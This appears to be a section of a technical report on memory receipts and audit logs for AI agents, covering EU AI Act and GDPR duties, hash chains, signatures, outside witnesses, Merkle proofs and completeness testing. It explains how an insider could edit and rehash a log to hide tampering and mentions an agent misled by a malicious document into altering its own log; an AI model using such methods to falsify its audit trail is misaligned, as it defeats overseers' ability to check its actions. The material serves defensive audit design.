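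**The AI Act's logging duties.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must be able to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, which is fairly close to a receipt's query path.

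Operators of those other systems must work out which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says typical logs cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. A stored record that changes a decision could reasonably count as a relevant event, though Article 12 leaves this open.

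Two further articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use those systems. Both must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

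Microsoft keeps audit logs of interactions with non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, but six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. A deployer that relied on those logs alone would therefore miss a six-month minimum by one to four days.

The duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of these: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. An agent that screens job applicants and remembers their earlier applications probably belongs to the first group, while one that answers questions about internet contracts is probably in neither.

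These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, sets their start dates at 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where equivalent product-safety rules can limit certain duties for the second group. The Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19, among other provisions, but not Article 26.

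**Access and erasure under the GDPR.** The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to information such as why an organisation uses it, who receives it, where it came from and how long the organisation plans to keep it. The copy must not harm the rights of others, which supports giving C-204 a view without C-118's details. The organisation normally has one month to reply.

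C-118's rights also cover information from C-118's sessions that appears on other customers' receipts. A search by customer number would find only C-118's own conversations, so the provider has to search by source session as well. It can then explain that a note based on C-118's sessions reached responses to other customers, without naming them.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right doesn't cover data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend legal claims. For high-risk systems, this creates a circular problem, because the AI Act's six-month rule is subject to data protection law, while the GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations. An operator can avoid most of this problem by designing receipts that remain useful after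 the personal details are deleted.

datenschutz notizen, a German site on data protection, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. It's only a minimum, though, and the GDPR allows an organisation to keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires. The provider would need a reason for the seventh month, such as the final bill on a yearly contract.

**HIPAA's audit controls.** In the United States, the audit-control standard in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. According to the US health department, HHS (2017), this applies to covered entities, such as hospitals and health insurers, and to their business associates, the companies that handle health information for them. A hospital that stored receipts but never reviewed them would meet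 only part of this requirement. The standard doesn't list fields to record or set a retention period.

A hospital must also check whether its agreement with a vendor covers the memory feature. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI turns off improved memory by default and warns that its business associate agreement doesn't cover the feature. Staff therefore shouldn't enter protected health information when using it, even if the system keeps receipts.

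## Making altered or missing receipts detectable

Suppose the provider had refused to honour the waiver and C-204 had complained to a regulator. The provider submits a receipt for resp-5518 that omits m-317, listing five records in the model's input instead of six, and argues that the model made a one-off mistake. If the audit log is an ordinary database table, the regulator can't tell whether someone deleted a row the week before. Wang and colleagues found this weakness throughout their survey. The agent systems, going by their descriptions, write traces to logs that their operators could later edit, shorten or reorder.

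The right protection depends on who might change the receipt:

| Who | What they could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who breaks into the log server | Edit or delete the receipts stored there | Hash chain and signatures, with the signing key on another machine |
| The agent, misled by a malicious document | Use its own credentials to change the log | A separate account for the program that writes receipts |
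| A log administrator | Edit a receipt and recalculate the hashes | A signing key and a second copy that the administrator can't reach |
| The operator | All of the above, using every key and every copy | A digest of the log that an outside party holds |

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1).

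Three receipts from 14 October might look like this, with made-up hashes:

| Entry | Content, shortened | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | resp-5517: m-004 injected | None | 3fa2… |
| 2 | resp-5518: m-004, m-317 and four others injected | 3fa2… | a81c… |
| 3 | resp-5519: m-004 and m-198 injected | a81c… | 5e90… |

An employee removes m-317 from entry 2. An auditor then checks the log:

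1. The auditor hashes entry 1 and gets 3fa2…, which matches the value in entry 2.
2. The auditor hashes the edited entry 2 and gets 77d4….
3. Entry 3 still contains a81c…, so entry 2 has changed since the software wrote entry 3.

The same check detects when someone inserts, moves or deletes an entry in the middle. It doesn't detect a deletion at the end, because entries 1 and 2 still match without entry 3.

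Both programs must hash exactly the same bytes. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, therefore hashes the previous line exactly as stored. Sahu notes that similar proposals first rewrite the record in a standard form, so the programs have to agree on that form, and extra fields may go unprotected. However, when the stored bytes are hashed, re-saving a file with different spacing breaks the chain. A broken link shows only that something changed, so someone still has to find out what.

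An employee who controls the whole log can avoid detection by rebuilding it. After editing entry 2, the employee writes 77d4… into entry 3, whose own hash becomes c20b…. Every link now matches, so only someone who kept the old value, 5e90…, can detect the change. At 1.2 GB of receipts a day, the log grows by about 58 GB between 14 October and 1 December, which a processor that hashes 1 GB a second can rehash in about a minute.

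### Signatures, custody and an outside witness

Digital signatures prevent people who can edit the log but don't have the signing key from forging valid receipts. The software signs each receipt with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A keyed hash would not serve an outside auditor as well, because anyone with the key needed to check it could also forge receipts. In Sahu's test, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts makes the signature check fail at line 1 and breaks the chain at line 2.

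A signing service normally signs whatever it receives, so an administrator who can call it could have the edited receipt signed too. The service can prevent this by storing the number and hash of the last entry it signed and rejecting a second entry with the same number. The auditor must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise, a forger could create a new key pair, sign everything again and put the new public key on every receipt.

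Sahu's design allows only one writer per chain, so a provider with 20 servers needs 20 chains. It also needs a protected list of the chains, because someone could delete an entire chain without breaking any links in the others.

A second copy of the log helps if the people who run the first one can't change it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) keep the audit store logically separate from the agent, and trust even that store only partially. They want the outside services an agent calls to keep their own records, based on the requests they receive rather than the agent's account of them. At the internet provider, the memory store could keep such records. If its log shows eight records returned for C-204's request and the receipt lists seven, someone has to explain the difference.

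None of this exposes tampering by an operator who controls the key, both copies and the memory store. Detecting that requires an outside party, or *witness*, to hold a digest of the log. The provider might send the witness the number of entries and the latest hash every hour. For the three receipts above, the witness would hold "3, 5e90…". If the provider later rebuilds the chain, its latest hash becomes c20b… and the auditor sees the mismatch. If the provider deletes entry 3, the auditor finds two entries instead of three.

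Someone can alter a receipt without detection until the witness receives a digest covering it, so the frequency of digests matters a great deal. C-204 received her answer at 10:42 and phoned that afternoon. If the provider sent one digest a day, at midnight, someone could have heard about her call, altered the receipt and rebuilt the chain before the witness had anything to compare it with. With hourly digests, the witness would have had a digest covering the receipt by 11:00, before she phoned.

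The time when the witness receives a digest is also better evidence than the receipts' timestamps, which come from the operator's own clock. It shows that the receipts existed by then, but not when the software wrote them.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and send each log's digest to a different witness. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that operators who need to guard against a compromised service register records with several services and check that the services agree. For most operators, naming one witness publicly in advance would be enough, because an auditor would then know whom to ask.

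Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a bare hash with an outside party reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. An hourly digest hides individual customers' interactions, but the witness can still infer from the entry count how busy the provider's support service is.

### Proving that the log contains one receipt

To check C-204's receipt against a daily digest, an auditor would need every later receipt from that day to follow the chain to its end. If traffic is even, this comes to about 0.7 GB, nearly all of it about other customers. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much smaller. The software hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one value, the *root*, is left. With four receipts, the tree looks like this:

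```
           root
          /    \
        ab      cd
       /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d
```

To prove that the tree contains C-204's receipt, whose hash is *b*, the provider gives the auditor the receipt and two other hashes, *a* and *cd*. The auditor calculates *b* from the receipt, combines it with *a* to get *ab*, combines that with *cd*, and compares the result with the root held by the witness. If the provider had altered the receipt, the result would not match.

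Each doubling of the number of receipts adds one hash to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 receipts, slightly more than the provider produces in a day, has 2²⁰ receipts at the bottom and therefore needs

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The auditor sees no other customer's receipt. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's receipts in their original order, so the provider can't replace old receipts without being detected.

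C-204 can't run this check on her restricted view because the hash covers the whole receipt. An auditor or the regulator would have to run it for her, unless the software hashes each field separately, adding a random value to each so that no one can guess the hidden fields from their hashes.

Chains and trees also have to remain verifiable after routine deletion. When the provider deletes receipts after 13 months, it has to keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting point. Destroying a customer's key doesn't break the chain, as long as the hashes cover the fields in their encrypted form.

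### What an intact log can still get wrong

The receipt for 14 October was wrong from the start. It lists approval d-52 for m-317 because the merge had attached another record's approval. A hash chain, a signature and a witness would all have preserved that mistake. Rampalli (2026) makes this point in a heading, "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty", in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*.

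These methods don't show that the software recorded every event, either. If the software never captured a read, the chain can still verify. Sahu therefore distinguishes an operator's claim that nobody has altered the log since the software wrote it, which a verified chain can support, from a claim that the log shows everything the agent did, which it can't. Supporting even the first claim requires that nobody has misused the key and that an outside party can confirm where the log ends.

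Sequence numbers reveal some missing receipts. The software should assign each response a number when the request arrives, and put that number on the receipt. If the program crashes before it saves receipt 5,518, the log jumps from 5,517 to 5,519, and the operator can look for a matching failure record. If the software assigns the number only when it saves the receipt, the next receipt becomes 5,518 and the log shows no gap.

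A part of the program that bypasses the receipt code never takes a number, so the operator also needs a count from an independent component. Suppose the gateway that delivers answers to customers counts 41,206 responses between 10:00 and 11:00, but the audit log has only 41,203 receipts for them. At least three receipts are missing. Comparing the two lists of response identifiers shows which ones. It is also safer than comparing totals, because an extra receipt, such as a duplicate or one left by a retry, can cancel out a missing one.

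Comparing the counts is useful only to the extent that the two components can fail independently. A bug in a shared library could affect both in the same way, and a dishonest person who controls both can make the counts agree. An outside count, such as the number of model calls on the provider's bill, is harder to alter, though it won't match the number of receipts exactly when a response takes several calls.

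### What the IETF has adopted

An operator who wants to use a standard format will find one adopted architecture and a large number of proposals. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define the architecture known as SCITT, which the IETF published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943. In SCITT, an organisation signs a statement and registers it with a *transparency service*, which keeps an append-only log and returns a proof of registration. The provider could register its hourly digest in this way. (SCITT calls the proof of registration a "receipt", so a memory receipt and a SCITT receipt are different things.)

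In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed three more documents that the SCITT working group had adopted. One, on programming interfaces, was with the IETF's editors for publication. The other two, which define forms of the proof, were not final.

The page also lists 39 related documents, about half of them on AI agents or other AI systems, judging by their titles. Most are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. A draft can have "scitt" in its name or "Standards Track" at the top even if the group hasn't adopted it. "Standards Track" is only the status the author hopes for, and it appears on Sharif (2026), *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual proposal for a hash-chained log format.

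Efforts to start a group on agent auditing have not succeeded so far. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session as a step towards one, but the request was marked "Declined" on 6 July. The draft charter, quoted by Brooks (2026) in *Re*, a message to an IETF mailing list, included plans to standardise data formats for interactions, delegation, authorisation and actions, but didn't mention memory. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their architecture in September, still as individuals.

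Several of the proposals concern what an agent did. Sahu's format has one signed record per action, and Sahu names seven other drafts that define something similar, including Sharif's. Another of the seven, *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), records whether an action was carried out, blocked or denied, or failed. Other proposals deal with memory directly. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) describes a store with versioned records, their provenance and an append-only history. Rampalli links an action to a hash of the memory store's state, so that a verifier can look up whether the information behind the action was in quarantine.

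*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) describes the closest design to a memory receipt. The program that fetches memories signs a record of which ones it selected, their order, and the hash of the exact text it passed on. The signed record also gives the number of memories left out for each reason. For C-204's search, it would show two exclusions by policy and one because of the length limit, but it would not identify m-083 as the memory that didn't fit. Ferro and Schrock omit those identifiers on purpose, since a list of excluded memories can disclose what a store contains.

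| Document | Status in late 2026 | Coverage of memory reads |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Adopted, Proposed Standard | None specifically, though an operator can register any signed statement |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual proposal | None of the four record types is for memory reads |
| Sahu | Individual proposal | Only if the operator chooses to record a read as an action |
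| Rampalli | Individual proposal | The state of the store, but no list of the records read |
| Ferro and Schrock | Individual proposal, experimental | Selected records and their exact text, up to the point where the memory program passes them on |

Even Ferro and Schrock's record doesn't establish that the text entered the model's context window or that the model used it, as they acknowledge. The provider could put the hash from such a record on the memory receipt and have the assembly code confirm that the same text went into the input. Any of these drafts may change or expire, so keeping the receipt's own format and adding an export later seems wiser than building the whole log around one of them.

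### An open-source implementation

*halo-record*, a free-software Python package by Brian Kuan, already does some of this. It writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data accesses and approvals to a hash-chained file. Before hashing each record, it puts the record in a standard form that includes the previous record's hash, or 64 zeros for the first record. Anyone can verify the file without a key, and the documentation suggests deleting a line from a sample log to see that the report detects the deletion.

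According to the tool's documentation, an operator who holds the chain can delete inconvenient entries and recalculate the hashes, or never log an event at all. The documented remedy is a witness that holds the record count and the latest hash. The witness can detect a deletion if it received a digest beforehand, but it can't detect an event that was never logged, because that event never enters the count. The tool's "completeness verdict" therefore checks only that the log still contains what it contained when the witness last received a digest.

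An operator can also run the witness, but then nobody else would trust it. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that Kuan plans to fund the project through a hosted witness service. Kuan told Zorz that vendors volunteer for such a log "because it closes deals", and that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Each record has a tag for how the tool obtained it, such as direct capture or import from existing traces, which helps an investigator judge how far to rely on it. According to Zorz, the tool's redaction looks for common formats of secrets and personal data. That should catch a card number, but it could easily miss "stopping lithium before pregnancy", even though the documentation says secrets and personal data stay out of the log "by construction". The event types listed in the documentation don't include injections, so an operator would have to add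 the memory receipt's own fields.

### When outside verification is worth the cost

Storing the extra data is a minor expense. A 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature add 96 bytes to each receipt, or 96 MB a day to the provider's 1.2 GB. An hourly digest adds less than 2 kB a day. Staff time is the main expense, because someone has to protect and replace the signing keys, deal with the witness, and investigate each broken link, including those caused by a careless file conversion. Someone also has to compare the log with the witness's digests regularly, or a rebuilt chain could go unnoticed for months.

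Wang and colleagues sensibly argue that an editable log is adequate for debugging, where the people who read the log also produce it, but not for an audit, where other people read it. An internal append-only log is enough for a company whose agent helps its own staff find documents, or for a team that only wants to know why a merge went wrong. A copy under another team's control is also worth keeping, mainly to guard against mistakes and dishonest employees.

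Outside verification becomes worthwhile when someone else has to rely on the receipts and the operator could gain by changing them. This applies to an agent that gives financial advice, makes payments or works for business customers under contract. The internet provider falls in between. A single cancellation fee wouldn't justify much effort, but the provider's agent makes promises to thousands of customers, any of which could be disputed. A signed chain and an hourly digest sent to one independent witness seem about right, and the provider can wait to register with several transparency services until a regulator or a large customer asks for it.

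The decision can't wait for the first dispute, though. If the provider had begun sending digests in November, the digests would have protected the October receipts from then on, but they couldn't have shown that nobody had changed C-204's receipt before then.

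## Testing whether the receipts are complete

Even if every hash in the provider's audit log matches the witness's digests, the receipts could still omit one injection in fifty, because the hashes cover only what the software wrote down. To find omissions, the provider has to compare its receipts with a record that the receipt code didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires such an independent record to support any claim that an agent's logs are complete.

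The provider can check the receipts against a copy of every request to the model, saved by a small program that runs between the agent's software and the model. This program should share no code with the receipt software.

Zhao and colleagues also want the claim fixed before anyone looks at the evidence, including the period it covers, the records needed, who writes them and the rule for deciding. The provider might claim that for one week in November, every memory record that reached the model appears on the right receipt in the right version. One confirmed omission contradicts this. If the recorder was down for an hour and nobody finds an omission elsewhere, the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and they call it "undecidable". The provider can still make a narrower claim that excludes that hour.

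### Planting marked records

The first test uses records that the tester can recognise anywhere:

1. The tester sets up test customers and writes records for them, each with one random code at the start of its text and another at the end.
2. The tester asks the agent questions that should bring these records into the model's input.
3. A program searches the recorder's copies for the codes. Each hit is an injection that certainly happened.
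4. The program looks for each of these injections on the receipts.

The codes belong in each record's text rather than in a label, because receipt software could treat a record labelled "test" differently. Putting two codes in each record also helps detect clipping. If only the first code reached the model, the receipt should show that the record was clipped.

If the tester plants 320 records and 300 reach the model, the sample size is 300. The tester can use the other 20 to check for false entries, since no receipt should list them as injected.

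The questions have to cover every route into the input, including pinned records, cached results, memory files and sub-agents, because each can lose events in a different way. A code rarely survives when a sub-agent summarizes what it read, so the tester checks the sub-agent's own input and the link between its receipt and the parent agent's.

The comparison also needs to be tested. Someone should switch off the receipt code for a few requests without telling the person who runs the comparison. If the comparison still finds no omissions, it doesn't work.

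### What 300 clean results establish

Suppose all 300 planted injections appear on the receipts. If the software misses a share *p* of injections, independently of each other, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the true miss rate *p* were 1%, the chance of seeing no omissions in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A miss rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so after a clean test the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, gives nearly the same limit (3/300). A single omission would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

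Even a 1% miss rate would leave 60,000 entries missing each day if the provider served a million responses with six injected records each. A fault that affects one injection in 1,000 would go undetected in a test of 300 about three times in four. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 injections with no missing entries, which the provider could collect in a month by planting 100 a day.

The calculation also assumes that the planted cases resemble real traffic. If 5% of real injections go through sub-agents and the receipts miss all of them, a test that plants records only for ordinary searches would find nothing wrong, although the true miss rate is 5%. Matching the real proportions would send 15 of the 300 planted cases through sub-agents, enough to expose a total failure. But if the receipts missed only one in ten sub-agent injections, those 15 cases would reveal no misses about a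 fifth of the time. Tests therefore need to oversample rare routes and report a separate result for each.

### Testing while parts of the system fail

Three hundred injections made while the system is running normally reveal little about what happens during an outage. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a program that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and must save every decision before answering. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and a checker compared that list with the log. Clients sent 155,946 requests across 70 runs, 65 of which included a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk. The log contained every decision that a client received.

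Shaw then weakened the database so that it confirmed each write before saving it to disk, and crashed it in five more runs. The checker found seven lost decisions, at least one in each run. The hash chain still verified every time because the lost entries were the newest ones. Without this control, the earlier count of zero could have meant that the checker was unable to detect losses.

The rule of three, applied to the 125,112 decisions that clients received, would put the loss rate below 0.0024%. Shaw rejects that figure because the decisions aren't independent and the risk is concentrated in the fraction of a second around each fault. Most of the faults occurred only five times. From five trials without a loss, we can conclude only that the chance of a loss is below about 45%, which is a fairer estimate. All the runs were also on one laptop.

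The provider can copy the method by stopping the audit log, the memory store and the receipt program in turn, midway through test responses, and checking every answer that the test customers received. It should also look for the opposite fault, a logged decision whose answer never reached the client, which happened with 287 requests in Shaw's runs. A receipt therefore needs a field for whether the response was delivered, or the provider will overcount the customers who read a false promise.

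### Comparing real inputs with their receipts

Planted records test only the routes that somebody thought of. To find other routes, the tester takes a random sample of real responses and tries to trace every passage in the recorder's copy of each input to the standing instructions, the conversation, a tool result or a record on the receipt. A passage that matches none of these sources may be an injection that the receipt missed.

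The test has to check each memory record in the inputs against the receipts, and each receipt entry marked "injected" against the inputs. Suppose 200 responses have 1,140 memory records in their inputs and 1,143 "injected" entries on their receipts, of which 1,131 match in record, version and text. Five of the remaining records are listed under the wrong version, four reached the model without an entry, and seven entries are for records that the software dropped after writing the receipt. The totals differ by only three, so comparing them would not reveal most of these errors.

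*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-way comparison on coding agents. It compared a ledger of the messages between the model and the harness, the software that runs the agent, with the harness's own record. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Some inputs will be impossible to check. In their study of delivered memory, Xu and colleagues exclude all of a run's usable memory deliveries from judgement if the recorded position of any memory text is missing, duplicated or wrong, or if an input has gaps. That is sensible for research on how agents use memory, but an acceptance test should report the excluded runs separately, because whatever damaged the recording may also have damaged the receipts.

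### Recovering an old version and its source

Next, the tester creates a record, lets the agent use it, and then edits it twice. A colleague, starting from the receipt alone, has to recover the text the model received and confirm its hash. The tester repeats this after a merge and after a deletion. Deleted text should be recoverable until its promised erasure date and unrecoverable afterwards, so the tester needs to check both before and after that date. The tester should make one edit directly in the database, without a new version number, to see whether the hash check detects it.

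Tracing a record to its source takes more judgement. Suppose the tester samples 400 records from a month of receipts. Staff wrote 40 of them, which have an author but no source session. The other 360 might give these results:

| Test of the source | Records that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The source field names a session | 353 | 98% |
| Someone can still open the relevant message | 331 | 92% |
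| The listed sources account for the whole text | 299 | 83% |

Version 2 of m-317 would have passed the first two tests and failed the third, because the merge dropped session s-88. The provider should report the figure from the third test. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction for actions. A log that shows a database call without its arguments or result covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from that log.

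A failure on the third test doesn't prove that the agent invented the record. *Memory Is a Derivation* warns that the citations attached to a memory may cover only part of the history behind it. The tester should search the customer's earlier sessions before calling a record unsupported, though that search may miss the right passage.

### Reconstructing responses against the clock

Someone from outside the team that built the receipts does this test, because an investigator in two years' time won't have the team's knowledge of which field is unreliable and whom to ask about it. The tester gets 20 response identifiers, the written instructions and an investigator's access. For each response, they have to list the records, versions, sources and approvals, and rebuild the input.

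Fifteen of the responses can be chosen at random. The other five should be difficult cases: one that involved several model calls, one that used a record someone has since edited, one that used a record that no longer exists, one that used no memory, and one whose receipt the tester has hidden. The investigator should report the last as "receipt missing". If they report instead that the agent used no memory, the receipts or the instructions need improvement.

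The tester checks the answers against the recorder's copies, because a plausible reconstruction can be wrong. Dai and colleagues gave agents' records to three AI models. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on, but they were poor at noticing altered records. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

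Timing should start when the complaint arrives, so that it includes any wait for access. The results should give the median time, the slowest time and the number of cases unfinished at the cut-off. An average of only the finished cases would look better as the investigator gave up on more hard ones. If a necessary log is kept for only 48 hours, a median of three days is a failure even if the work is thorough.

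### Trying to open receipts without permission

The tester also tries to open C-204's receipt as another customer, as a support employee with no open case, and as the security administrator, none of whom should see it in full. In each role, the tester tries the normal page, the search function, the programming interface and any exported copies. The tester then asks the agent, as a customer might, to use its file tools to find and print its receipts.

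Every attempt by an unauthorised person to open a receipt should fail and leave an entry in the access log. The error message should be the same as for a receipt that doesn't exist, since "access denied" would confirm that the receipt exists. An authorised investigator then opens the same receipt to check that the system isn't refusing everybody. Even one successful unauthorised attempt is a fault to fix before launch.

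### Four measures to report

With the invented figures above, and invented times, the provider's results would look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injections with a receipt | Injections correctly listed, divided by all injections in the recorder's copies | 1,131 of 1,140, or 99.2% |
| Receipt entries that match the input | Matching entries, divided by all entries marked "injected" | 1,131 of 1,143, or 99.0% |
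| Records traceable to a source session | Records whose listed sources account for the whole text, divided by those sampled, without staff-written ones | 299 of 360, or 83% |
| Time to reconstruct | From complaint to checked findings | Median 50 minutes, slowest finished case 3 hours, 2 of 20 unfinished after 4 hours |

Nian and colleagues define similar measures for agents' actions but say they have no empirical guidance on what score is good enough. The first two measures probably shouldn't have a pass mark. The receipt code missed each of the four records without an entry for some reason, and the next record it misses might be the one behind a complaint. The provider should find the cause of every omission and repeat the test after each change to the code that assembles the input. Old records may have lost their sources for good, so for traceability and time the provider can instead set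 a target that suits the harm its agent could do.

### How well current systems do

Few published results measure any of this for agent memory, and the nearest evidence comes from coding agents. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had tampered with them. Across five harnesses, including SWE-agent, the checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

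In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues labeled 88 of 435 works as dealing with audit, compared with 269 for retrieval and 200 for writing. A work could have several labels, and it could get the audit label without measuring whether a log was complete. The corpus is curated, so 88 of 435 isn't an estimate for the whole field. But most of the later searches deliberately looked for work on governance, which makes the low count harder to dismiss.

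The survey also introduces AOEP-v0, a test of whether a memory system keeps the information needed to govern it. The test program replays a scripted series of events, such as a restart, a withdrawn permission and a deletion request. It then asks neutral questions and evaluates the answers by fixed rules, without relying on the system's own report of what it did. In the pilot, seven systems went through nine such scripts. They had 15 obligations to meet, including recording deletions, reporting current permissions, flagging conflicts and logging rollbacks. Another 41 checks tested for leaks.

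| System | Obligations met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the test's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three stores of raw event text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own package, in one local setup | 3 | 36 |

The system without memory leaked nothing because it stored nothing, which is why the two scores are separate. The three raw stores retrieved text in different ways but met the same obligations. A model could work out from the text that a value had been deleted or an instruction quarantined, but the stores had no fields for the permissions in force, unresolved conflicts or rollbacks. Extracting facts gave worse results because it discarded structure the raw text had preserved. Changing the model didn't help either. With every event in the input, three small models each met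 seven obligations and a fourth met four.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small pilot and don't present it as a verdict on Mem0 or on deployed products. They didn't add the missing fields to a fact-extracting store and rerun the test, so it's unclear whether such a store could pass with modest changes. None of the 15 obligations they describe is to log a read or an injection, so a system could meet them all without producing a memory receipt.

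Wang and colleagues looked for benchmarks that follow the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory updates to the answer, its effects and any repair. They found none among the 25 entries in their catalogue. The catalogue's two memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryArena, do not test whether a memory can be traced to its source. A suitable benchmark may exist outside the survey, which covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points.

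Wang and colleagues also found no agreed definition of a complete trace. They suggest measuring completeness with specially instrumented runs, in which a reference program logs everything and the ordinary trace is scored against that log. The provider's recorder and planted records do this for one agent and one kind of event. Without a shared definition, a vendor's claim of "99% complete" can be compared with the provider's 99.2% only if the vendor explains what it counted.
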